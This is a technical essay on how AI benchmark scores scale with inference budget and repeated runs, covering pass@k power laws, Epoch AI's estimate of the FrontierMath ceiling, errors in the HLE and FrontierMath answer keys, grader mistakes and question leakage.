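HealthBench gained 14.2 points from resubmission, more than twice as many as FrontierMath. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million still added only 0.3 points, because the resubmissions come early and three submissions gave 90% of the gain from resubmission.

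The two figures also measure different things. The token curve averages scores between 0 and 1, whereas the resubmission analysis counts a run as a success if its best score passes 0.38, the median over all runs. Because the threshold is the median, the 50.1% success rate for a single run is close to one half by construction. A small improvement in a reply can also turn a failure into a success if it moves the score past the threshold, and taking the best of several noisy grades raises scores further.

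Feedback from the scaffold that reported only how many points a reply had earned out of the total had no significant effect on success. Yen and colleagues gave more detailed feedback on a set of hard HealthBench conversations, with a stricter pass mark of at least 75% of the points plus safety conditions. Five independent attempts passed between 0% and 7.5% of the time, depending on the model, while five attempts with detailed feedback passed between 50% and 80% of the time.

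These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best feedback setting for each model on the same tasks. Such feedback can also reveal part of the grading checklist. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the models could write much better replies once they knew what the physicians wanted, and that more compute didn't help them guess it.

Yen and colleagues also found that replacing a model's earlier attempts with a summary lowered success on HealthBench by 14.4 points and on DKR by 6.1, but made almost no difference in coding. The AISI scaffold also summarises long transcripts. On a long HLE run, a summary that leaves out some rejected answers could lead the model to try them again.

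### What someone without an answer key can get

FrontierMath's gain from longer first attempts is the easiest to use. At least 5.3 of its 11.7 late points came from runs whose first submission was right, so a user who gave the model 10 million tokens and took its first answer would have gotten those points.

Users would not get most of HLE's gain in practice. Without feedback, the gain is 9.3 points, but a user who took only the first submission would get none of it, and one who took the last would get only some. The 25.2-point gain with feedback requires someone who can recognise the right answer.

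That person doesn't need to know the answer in advance. A classicist could check a proposed great-grandfather against the sources much faster than they could search all of Greek mythology, so a list of a dozen candidates might be very useful to them.

When nobody can check the answers, a user can run the model several times and take the most common one. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on the GSM8K school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one response to 88.2% with a majority vote over nine. Having copies of the model debate each other reached 83.0% with the same number of responses.

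Voting would gain less on HLE than pass@10 does, because pass@10 gives credit for questions that only one run in ten solves, and a vote usually gets those wrong. McFadyen and colleagues chose pass@k over voting because no single voting rule suits all five benchmarks. But HLE's answers are short enough to tally, so a vote over the final answers of their existing no-feedback runs would show how much of the 18.9-point gain a user could get in practice.

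## Estimating the ceiling

An evaluator can estimate a model's ceiling either by extending the curve of score against tokens beyond the largest budget tried, or by running the model many times on the same problems and inferring from its failures how many it could ever solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI used repeated runs to argue that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models available then.

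### Extending the curve

Suppose a model takes a benchmark at five budgets between 100,000 and 10 million tokens and scores 17%, 23%, 30%, 36% and 43% (invented figures). An evaluator could fit a straight line against the logarithm of the budget:

S(T) = −48.1 + 13.0 · log₁₀(T)

A curve that levels off at a ceiling C would also be reasonable:

S(T) = C / (1 + e^(−r · (log₁₀(T) − m)))

Here m is the point on the logarithmic axis where the score reaches half of C, and r controls how quickly the score rises. The table compares the line with two such curves, one with a ceiling of 60% (r = 0.9, m = 6) and one with a ceiling of 80% (r = 0.72, m = 6.75).

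| Budget (tokens) | Measured | Straight line | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| 300,000 | 23 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| 1 million | 30 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| 3 million | 36 | 36.1 | 36.3 | 36.1 |
| 10 million | 43 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| 100 million | – | 55.9 | 51.5 | 56.9 |
| 1 billion | – | 68.9 | 56.2 | 66.8 |
| 10 billion | – | 81.9 | 58.4 | 73.0 |

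All three fits come within 0.7 points of every measurement. They are within a point of each other at 10 million tokens but 13 points apart at 1 billion. The line passes 100% at about 250 billion tokens, so it must be wrong somewhere, but the five measured scores don't show where.

Measuring the same five budgets more carefully would hardly help to tell the three fits apart, because a test of 100 questions has a sampling error of several points. Larger budgets would separate them slowly. At 100 million tokens, ten times the old maximum, the curve with a 60% ceiling would fall four or five points below the other two, but the line and the curve with an 80% ceiling would still be only a point apart.

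Short extrapolations are much more reliable. For the next doubling, from 10 million to 20 million tokens, the three fits give gains of 3.9, 3.1 and 4.2 points. An evaluator can therefore forecast the gain from the next doubling fairly well, even with data that barely constrain the ceiling.

Extending a straight line far enough gives absurd answers on the real benchmarks. The six models in the AISI study averaged 62.5% on FrontierMath at 10 million tokens and had been gaining 11.7 points per tenfold increase, so the line would reach 100% at about 16 billion tokens. On HLE, they averaged 41.7% at 5 million tokens and had been gaining 6.3 points per tenfold increase, so reaching 100% would take about 9 quadrillion. Most of the HLE curves had already slowed before the cap, and the 12 FrontierMath problems are too few to tell whether gains there have started to slow.

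When a curve is still rising at its right edge, the last score is a lower bound on the model's ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues call such scores "budget-censored lower bounds". The invented model's ceiling is at least 43%, and the slope at the edge suggests that it is higher but doesn't show by how much. A flat edge doesn't give an upper bound, because a cumulative curve can start rising again.

### The chance of solving a problem in k runs

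Repeated runs offer a different kind of evidence, because they show how often a model solves each problem. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves problem i in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over the P problems of a benchmark gives

pass@k = 1 − (1/P) · Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, the model solves 30 with p = 0.8 per run and another 30 with p = 0.05. The last 40 may be problems the model can never solve (p = 0), or problems it solves once in a thousand runs on average (p = 0.001).

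| Runs | Expected problems solved if p = 0 for the last 40 | Expected problems solved if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 40.1 | 40.4 |
| 32 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 85.3 |
| 10,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 |

The two versions differ by about one problem after 32 runs, which is less than the sampling noise, and by 25 problems after 1,000 runs. The ceiling is 60% in one version and 100% in the other, but an evaluator who stops at 32 runs can't tell which ceiling applies.

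As a rule of thumb, k runs solve only the problems whose p, the chance that a single run solves them, is larger than about 1/k. A problem with p equal to 1/k has about a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after k runs.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model which gives every possible sequence of words a nonzero probability will solve every problem if it has unlimited tries. The literal ceiling for repeated runs is therefore always the highest score the answer key allows. A useful ceiling needs a limit on the number of runs, such as "solvable in 1,000 tries".

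Whether anyone can recognise the right answer also matters. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark up to 10,000 times each. It solved 82.9% of them at least once in 100 attempts and 98.44% in 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with the best automatic method for choosing one answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

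### Power laws in repeated sampling

Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves followed a simple formula, with constants a and b for each model and benchmark:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

Once a model has solved most of the problems, the left-hand side nearly equals the share still unsolved, so under the formula every tenfold increase in tries cuts that share by the same factor. If b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries cut it in half. The formula did not fit every case. One curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on problems written for a proof checker, clearly departed from it. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved no problems on the programming benchmark CodeContests in 10,000 tries.

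The formula is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls much faster. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that every try fails is 0.6% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 200. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from Pythia models on MATH problems and from attempts to trick commercial models into breaking their safety rules. Failures did fall exponentially on each individual problem or prompt.

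The slower decline comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)ᵏ is then 1/(k + 1), so 9 tries leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 tries leave 1%, and 999 tries leave 0.1%. Easy problems are solved early, and the remaining failures come from a shrinking group of problems with very small p.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the curve follows a power law with exponent b if the number of problems near p = 0 varies like p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. An even spread gives b = 1, and a value below 1 means that problems pile up close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why the curve for attempts to trick one version of Llama 3 rose faster than any power law. The attempts succeeded on every prompt within the number of tries allowed, so there was no pile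 near zero.

The ceiling depends on problems that the model rarely solves, and their success rates are the hardest to measure. With 32 tries per problem, an evaluator can't distinguish a success rate of 0.01 per try from 0.0001, because both will usually produce zero successes.

Fitting a power law to a short series of runs can therefore go badly wrong. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons. The estimates for different k come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also be a sum of a fast part and a slow part, with the fast part dominating at first. As an invented example, let the unsolved share be

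0.6/k + 0.1/k^0.1

The share of problems left unsolved is 70% after one try and 13.9% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.6% will remain unsolved after 1,000 tries, but the true figure is 5.1%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter distribution between 0 and 1. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes and failures most likely, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also give extra tries to the problems that look hardest, since knowing whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75 barely helps predict pass@k at large k. With 10,000 tries in total across a benchmark, their forecasts came much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 tries on every problem.

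The beta-distribution method can estimate how many problems 1,000 tries would solve, but it can't test whether some problems are out of reach altogether. It assumes that every problem has a probability p above zero of being solved on each try, because a beta distribution puts no problems at exactly zero. Its forecast therefore always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. The method also assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't apply to answers that a model revises within one long run.

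### Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the most informative repeated-run experiment on FrontierMath. It starts from Brown and colleagues' finding that pass@k often grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. If that held for FrontierMath, enough runs would eventually solve nearly all of it.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, with a budget of 1 million tokens per run, ten times its usual limit at the time. GPT-5 scored 29%, up from 25% under the smaller budget. Since it had hit the old limit on only 3% of the problems, at least part of that rise was probably chance. It never hit the new limit, so the token budget did not censor these results.

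A bug in the evaluation software caused the runs to use GPT-5's medium reasoning effort instead of high. Epoch AI thought the difference was small, since on its standard scaffold high effort scored 27% and medium scored 25%, but said that the ceiling at high effort could be a few points higher.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 | Gain from the last doubling (points) | Gain if p followed a beta distribution (points) |
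|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The gain from each doubling of the number of runs was about one point smaller than the last. Logarithmic growth would have kept the gain at 5.4 points per doubling and reached 56% after 32 runs. Epoch AI extrapolated the shrinking gains to 0.5 points at 64 runs and nothing after that, and concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%.

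The last column is calculated from the one beta distribution that matches the results for 1 run and for 32 runs. The calculated gains fall from 4.1 to 2.8 points, much more gradually than the real ones, so a plain beta distribution describes GPT-5 poorly. The data look more like a mixture in which GPT-5 has some chance of solving many problems and little or no chance of solving a large remainder.

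The estimate of "below 50%" also holds under a different assumption. If each doubling adds 70% as much as the one before, which roughly matches the last few rows, the remaining gains add up to 3.5 points and the curve levels off just under 50%. If the gains shrank more slowly, the total would pass 50%. Epoch AI acknowledged that the curve might grow very slowly without limit. If every further doubling added 1.5 points, ten more doublings would bring the total to 61%, though that would take about 33,000 runs.

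### What zero successes exclude

Epoch AI checked this estimate by running ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, and none was solved. This raises separate questions about each problem and about the unsolved problems as a group.

A problem with success chance p yields no successes in 132 tries with probability (1 − p)¹³². This falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so a problem with a higher chance would very probably have been solved at least once. But Epoch AI picked these problems because the first 32 tries had all failed, so a stricter calculation uses only the 100 new tries on each problem, which raises the limit to about 3%. Pooling the 1,000 new tries across all ten problems gives a tighter limit of about 0.3% on their average success chance.

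Let f be the share of all unsolved problems that GPT-5 would solve given 100 more tries at each. The probability that it solves none of ten randomly drawn unsolved problems is (1 − f)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at f = 26%. So the check is compatible with GPT-5 solving as many as a quarter of the unsolved problems with 100 more tries at each.

How many problems that is depends on which group the ten came from. According to a footnote in the Epoch AI article, no other model had solved them either, so they came from the 125 problems that no run of any model had solved, not from all 156 that GPT-5 had failed. The check did not cover the other 31, which GPT-5 is more likely to solve with more tries because some other model already had.

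If GPT-5 could solve all 31 of those and 26% of the 125, it would reach 197 problems, or 68%, so the check alone can't show that the ceiling is below 50%. The evidence for that is the shrinking gains. The check mainly rules out the possibility that there are many problems GPT-5 gets right once in every 30 or 40 tries.

The attempts could still have missed problems that the model has a much smaller chance of solving. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would get all ten right once in 1,024 tries on average, and would need 709 tries to have an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach. If all ten chosen problems had been like this, there would have been a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 attempts succeeded.

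HLE gives a much weaker basis for this estimate, because the AISI study made only ten runs per question. Ten failures rule out only success rates above 26% per run. A question that a model gets right one time in ten will still be unsolved after ten runs 35% of the time, so more runs may solve many of the unsolved questions.

More runs on HLE would also produce more lucky guesses, so pass@k could rise from guessing alone. FrontierMath's answers mostly prevent this. Running ten unsolved HLE questions another 100 times each would still be worthwhile if someone also counted the model's distinct answers, because a correct answer that appears among 60 different ones is weak evidence of ability.

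### From 57% to "under 70%"

Epoch AI then pooled everything it had run on the same 290 problems, 127 runs in all. The pool contained:

- the 32 GPT-5 runs
- 52 runs of various models from its benchmarking site
- 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent
- 20 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini
- one run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think
- six leftover test runs

Together they solved 165 problems, or 57%. The best single run had solved 29%.

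Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two of these six groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent was the only model in the pool with a web search tool, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results from the literature. Different models mostly solved the same problems, which suggests that adding another model of the same generation would not have raised the total much.

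Epoch AI estimated the ceiling by adding to the 57% what unlimited further runs would solve. ChatGPT Agent had risen from 27% with one run to 49% with sixteen, and each doubling added about a point less than the one before, so further runs would add about 6 points. GPT-5 would add less than a point. Epoch AI assumed that the two models' gains would not overlap, which brought the total to 64%. It had no good curve for the other models, so it assumed they would add another 6 points combined, for a ceiling of 70%.

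Assuming no overlap raises the estimate, so in that respect 70% is cautious. Epoch AI acknowledged that its allowance for the other models is a guess. It also supposed that up to 10% of the problems might be faulty, and concluded that about 20% were sound but out of reach.

The estimate therefore applied only to the models of October 2025, making independent attempts with up to 1 million tokens and one submission each, mostly without web search. A problem counted as within reach if any attempt succeeded, whether or not a user could have picked out the right answer. The estimate also relied on the assumptions that gains would keep shrinking beyond the last measured run and that the answer key at the time was correct for at least 90% of the problems.

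### How the estimate fared

The estimate concerned models that existed in October 2025, so a high score by a newer model can't refute it. Later scores can show whether the problems older models had solved once were the ones newer models learned to solve reliably, which is what Epoch AI expected.

On the uncorrected Tiers 1–3, single-run scores rose from 29% to 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to OpenAI, and to 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring of 2026. Corrections to the problems can't explain this rise, because the main correction came later. Better models explain most of it, although the runs also differed in how much compute the models used. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that at least one model had solved by October. The whole increase could therefore have come from models solving the same problems more reliably, though the score alone doesn't prove it.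 GPT-5.4 Pro was 20 points short of the 70% that Epoch AI had projected for the first half of 2026.

Tier 4 shows more clearly where new models gained, because Epoch AI tracked which problems had never been solved. By October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 private problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the total had grown to 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run. That run solved 15 problems, four of which no model had solved before.

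GPT-5.2 Pro beat the previous record of nine problems by six. Two of those came from solving known problems more reliably and four from solving problems that no earlier model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, or 18 problems, and earlier models had already solved all but one of them. The set of problems that any model has ever solved is a fair guide to what the next model will solve, but the next model may also solve problems outside it.

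GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, so the gap reflects changes in both the model and the benchmark. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same. Part of the gap would therefore have appeared without a new model.

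The correction also suggests that the October estimate allowed for too few errors. At the time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and it allowed for 10% to be generous. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

Suppose a third of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty and nobody could get credit for a faulty one. Only about 193 problems, or 67%, would then be solvable, slightly less than Epoch AI's ceiling of 70%. The October models would have solved 165 of those 193 solvable problems, or 85%. Up to three quarters of the 125 unsolved problems would be faulty, including perhaps seven or eight of the ten that GPT-5 tried 100 more times.

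This is the extreme case, because a model can get credit for a faulty problem if it makes the same mistake as the problem's author, and some flagged errors may have been false alarms. Even in a milder case, the share of sound problems beyond the October models' reach was probably well below Epoch AI's 20%. The estimate that under 70% of the benchmark was within reach may have been right, partly because errors in the answer key made a higher score impossible.

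Regrading the old runs would separate the two effects for the October models. Where the correction changed only the answer, Epoch AI could simply compare the stored answers from the 32 GPT-5 runs with the new key. Where it changed the wording of the problem, the model would have to try again. Epoch AI has already regraded runs on a small scale. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem, regraded the earlier runs and found that several models had solved it.

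## Checking the answer key and the grader

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for FrontierMath allowed for faults in 10% of the problems, but eight months later Epoch AI had found faults in 42%. Errors on that scale lower the highest score a model can reach and change how steeply its score appears to rise with inference budget.

Let e be the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong. A perfect solver always gives the true answer, so it is marked wrong on those questions and scores 1 − e. HLE's best score in September 2026 was 61.4%, and the headroom above it depends heavily on e.

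| Share of wrong answers (e) | Score of a perfect solver | Room left above 61.4% | Part of the missing 38.6 points due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38.6 points | none |
| 5% | 95% | 33.6 points | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 18.6 points | 52% |

The table assumes that the best model gets no credit on faulty questions. Real models sometimes do, by making the same mistake as the question's author. If a is a model's accuracy on the sound questions and m is its chance of matching a wrong reference answer, its score is

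S = (1 − e) · a + e · m

A score above 1 − e is therefore possible, but only for a model that guesses the key's mistakes or has seen the key.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers kept a question only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly doesn't match the key. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100, had wrong answers and all of them got through, they would make up 16% of the roughly 13,000 that passed. The filter would have multiplied the error rate by about five, even if the question writers were no more careless than usual.

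After the filter, human reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. After the release, HLE's makers also paid the public to report faulty questions until March 2025.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using one of its own agents and independent experts (Ríos 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The contradicted answers cover about 93 questions, so a perfect solver would score only about 96% on HLE even if every other answer were right.

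Humanity's Last Exam reports its own review of a health-focused subset, which found 18% expert disagreement. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule the paper describes as close to FutureHouse's. So part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from how many experts must object. A disputed answer may also be right, since the dissenting expert could have missed the paper that settles the matter. These rates may not apply to mathematics, which makes up about 41% of HLE and has answers that are easier to check.

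In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, some of whom work on its Qwen models, checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several leading models attempted it eight times. Internal reviewers then accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and another group of experts settled the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

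This doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's answers are wrong. Ten of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues recorded concern the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. They also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some questions may be classed as uncertain only because nobody tried to fix them.

The change in scores gives a better estimate of the share of flawed questions. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the exam. This estimate is rough because it assumes both comparisons cover the same questions.

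The gain may be somewhat too large, because questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key were more likely to attract attention than questions on which the models and the key shared a mistake. Such an audit will tend to find the errors that lower models' scores and miss the ones that raise them. Zhai and colleagues say, however, that experts made the decisions and that the models' answers were only supporting evidence.

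Together, the audits make an error rate of around 20% plausible for HLE as a whole. A perfect solver could then get only about 80%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% would already be more than three quarters of that.

### The corrected FrontierMath

FrontierMath had many more errors than an early review suggested. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of its problems and found errors in about 5%. The corrected version that Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

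| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the correction | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems now | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark at the time, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The correction raised scores across the board but barely changed the ranking of models. This is expected if no model gets credit on faulty problems, because every score is then multiplied by 1 − e, where e is the fraction of problems that are faulty. With 42% of the problems faulty, two models that would score 80% and 70% on a correct key would score about 46% and 41%, which preserves their order but shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 6.

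Removing problems also raises scores without any new correct answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, or 38%. If it failed all seven problems that Epoch AI later removed, its score on the remaining 41 would be 44%.

However, many of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 must have been solvable. If none had been, only about 166 of the 290 private problems could have been solved, and the models of October 2025 had together solved 165. That would mean they had solved practically every sound problem, while Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, missed 13% of the corrected set in its run. More likely, some faults were gaps in the wording that a model could fill in correctly, or mistakes that models shared with the author. The old scores were too low, but by less than the 42% share of faulty problems suggests.

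Tier 4's corrected answer key now seems to allow a score close to 100%. AI systems have solved every problem at least once, and a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by luck when that answer is a large integer. However, the key isn't fully independent of the models being tested, because OpenAI had access to the solutions of some Tier 4 problems and Epoch AI used AI systems in its review.

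The correction also matters for the AISI study, which very likely used the old versions of the 12 public problems, because the newest model it tested dates from March and the correction from June. At the benchmark's overall error rate, about five of the 12 would have been faulty. At most four can have been unsolvable, though, because five would have limited every model to 58%, and the six models averaged 62.5%. With four unsolvable problems, the limit would be 67%, and a FrontierMath curve that flattened near it would reflect errors in the answer key rather than the limit of the model's ability. Comparing the old and new versions of the 12 problems would show how many were faulty.

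### How often the grader is wrong

McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade their HLE runs. To check its grading, they had two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, grade 228 of those runs, which contained 2,374 submissions to 20 questions. The two stronger models agreed on all but three submissions, and McFadyen and colleagues treated their shared verdicts as correct.

By that standard GPT-4o-mini rejected 22 of 184 correct answers (12%) and accepted one of 2,186 wrong ones (0.05%), so it is a strict grader. All three models compared the submissions with the same reference answers, so the check can't detect errors in the key.

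*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of human graders who make mistakes, and it applies to automatic ones as well. If θ is the true share of correct answers, s the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one, the observed score is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

The six models averaged 24.4% on their first HLE submissions. With s = 0.88 and α = 0.0005, the true average would be 27.7%, so grading errors would have lowered the average by about three points. This correction is rough because 22 of the grader's 23 mistakes came from three of the 20 questions, and a different sample of questions could give quite a different miss rate.

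The grader rarely accepts a wrong answer, but when a run needs only one accepted answer, the risk grows with the number of wrong answers submitted. If the grader accepts each wrong answer with probability α and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

| False-acceptance rate per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
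| 0.05% (measured) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.26% (top of the 95% interval) | 0.26% | 2.6% | 22.9% |

McFadyen and colleagues compare these rates with the 18.9 points that HLE gained from ten separate runs, and conclude that the grader can't explain the gain. But the 0.5% figure is too favourable, because each run contained about ten submissions, so ten runs produced about 100 answers. At the top of the interval, the grader would wrongly pass almost a quarter of the questions that a model never solves.

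That is a worst case, because the grader's mistakes cluster on a few questions. Most questions are probably at almost no risk, and the paper's conclusion is likely to be right. But a single false acceptance on 20 questions is weak evidence, so an evaluator who allows hundreds of answers per question should regrade every accepted answer with a stronger model. This takes little compute because far fewer answers are accepted than rejected.

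HealthBench's grader is much noisier. The two stronger models roughly agreed on 271 replies, and GPT-4o-mini gave 17% of these a grade more than 0.2 too high, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and 18% a grade more than 0.2 too low. Errors in both directions cancel out in an average over many replies, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, but their curves score each run by its highest-graded reply. They measured a standard deviation of 0.24 for the errors. If a run produces three replies of equal quality and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the three grades will be about 0.2 too high on average. Errors on the same conversation are probably correlated, which would make the bias smaller.

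### What the errors do to slopes

The formula for a faulty key also applies at every budget T:

S(T) = (1 − e) · a(T) + e · m(T)

Suppose a fifth of the questions have wrong reference answers, and a model's accuracy on the other questions rises by 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the model never matches a wrong reference answer, the measured slope is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 points. The wrong reference answers therefore flatten the curve as well as lowering the score.

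Oracle feedback can make an error in the answer key look like a gain from extra inference. Suppose the true answer to a counting problem is 5, but its author overlooked a case and wrote 4 in the key. Without feedback, a model that works out 5 keeps submitting it until the repetition guard ends the run as a failure. With feedback, the scaffold marks 5 as wrong, the model eventually tries 4, and the run ends as a success. The curve then shows a late gain, although the model used the extra tokens to replace the right answer with the wrong one.

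With feedback, a model may reach wrong reference answers more easily than expected, since many of them are natural mistakes made by experts, which a model can list. Suppose that between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, the chance that the model matches a wrong key rises from 0 to 25%. That adds 5 points to the score, or 2.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the measured slope becomes about 9.0, although the true slope on sound questions is still 8. The same faulty key can therefore make the slope too low without feedback and too high with it, so part of the difference between the two HLE conditions in the AISI study may come from errors in the key.

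When the grader misses a correct answer, the effect is like a temporary error in the key. If GPT-4o-mini rejects a correct answer in a run with feedback, the model is told to move on and may never return to that answer. If it does return and the grader accepts the answer, the success is recorded at a larger budget than it should be, which makes the curve too low at small budgets and too steep afterwards.

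An evaluator with a corrected key can repair part of this without running the models again. They can regrade runs without feedback, because the key didn't affect what the model did. In runs with feedback, they can safely regrade only the first submission, because the later ones depended on messages based on the old key. They could still use the stored submissions to measure how often the problem occurred. For each HLE question whose answer Zhai and colleagues changed, they could count the feedback runs in which the model submitted the new answer first and later got credit for the old one.

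### Leaked questions

Leaked questions raise scores. HLE's 2,500 questions have been public since 2025, and a private set is held back to check for overfitting. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

FrontierMath's private problems are better protected, but the AISI study used the 12 public ones. Besiroglu and colleagues published the first five, with solutions, in November 2024, six months before the oldest of the six models came out. If newer models were trained on the public problems, the study would overstate progress between generations.

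A model that remembers an answer should give it on its first submission in almost every run. That raises scores at low budgets and leaves less to gain at high budgets, so simple memorisation makes the curve flatter. There is little sign of this in the AISI data. The newer models had steeper FrontierMath curves, and on the problems they could solve, they used about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest model, though that difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 12 problems, the study can't rule out that a model had memorised one or two. A model might also remember a method but still need a long run to carry it out, and leakage would then add to the gains at high budgets.

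On HLE, a model with a search tool could come across the question itself, together with its answer or one of the audits. The chance of that grows with the budget, because a longer run allows more searches. This could affect any HLE score from a model that can browse, but not the AISI runs, which had no tools. On the private FrontierMath problems, search should mostly help in legitimate ways, because the benchmark has no pure look-up problems, according to Epoch AI.

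OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raises a separate concern. OpenAI commissioned the original problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details. So far, OpenAI's scores on the held-out problems show no clear sign of an advantage from this access.

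For its newer benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems, Epoch AI plans to drop any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the rest. That can't work for HLE, where every answer was known before the exam came out, so only its private questions can be used for such a comparison.

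## Comparing models and reporting scores while curves still rise

The token budget can change the order of the models, whereas errors in an answer key mostly lower every model's score. In an invented example, model A scores 44% on HLE with 64,000 tokens and gains 3 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 36% and gains 9. If both trends continued, B would overtake A at about 1.4 million tokens.

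| Budget (total tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| 640,000 | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| 1.4 million | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| 5 million | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| 50 million | 52.7% | 62.0% |

A leaderboard that stops runs at 64,000 tokens puts A ahead by 8 points, and one that stops them at 5 million puts B ahead by about 3. The curves cross where B's faster gains have made up the initial gap:

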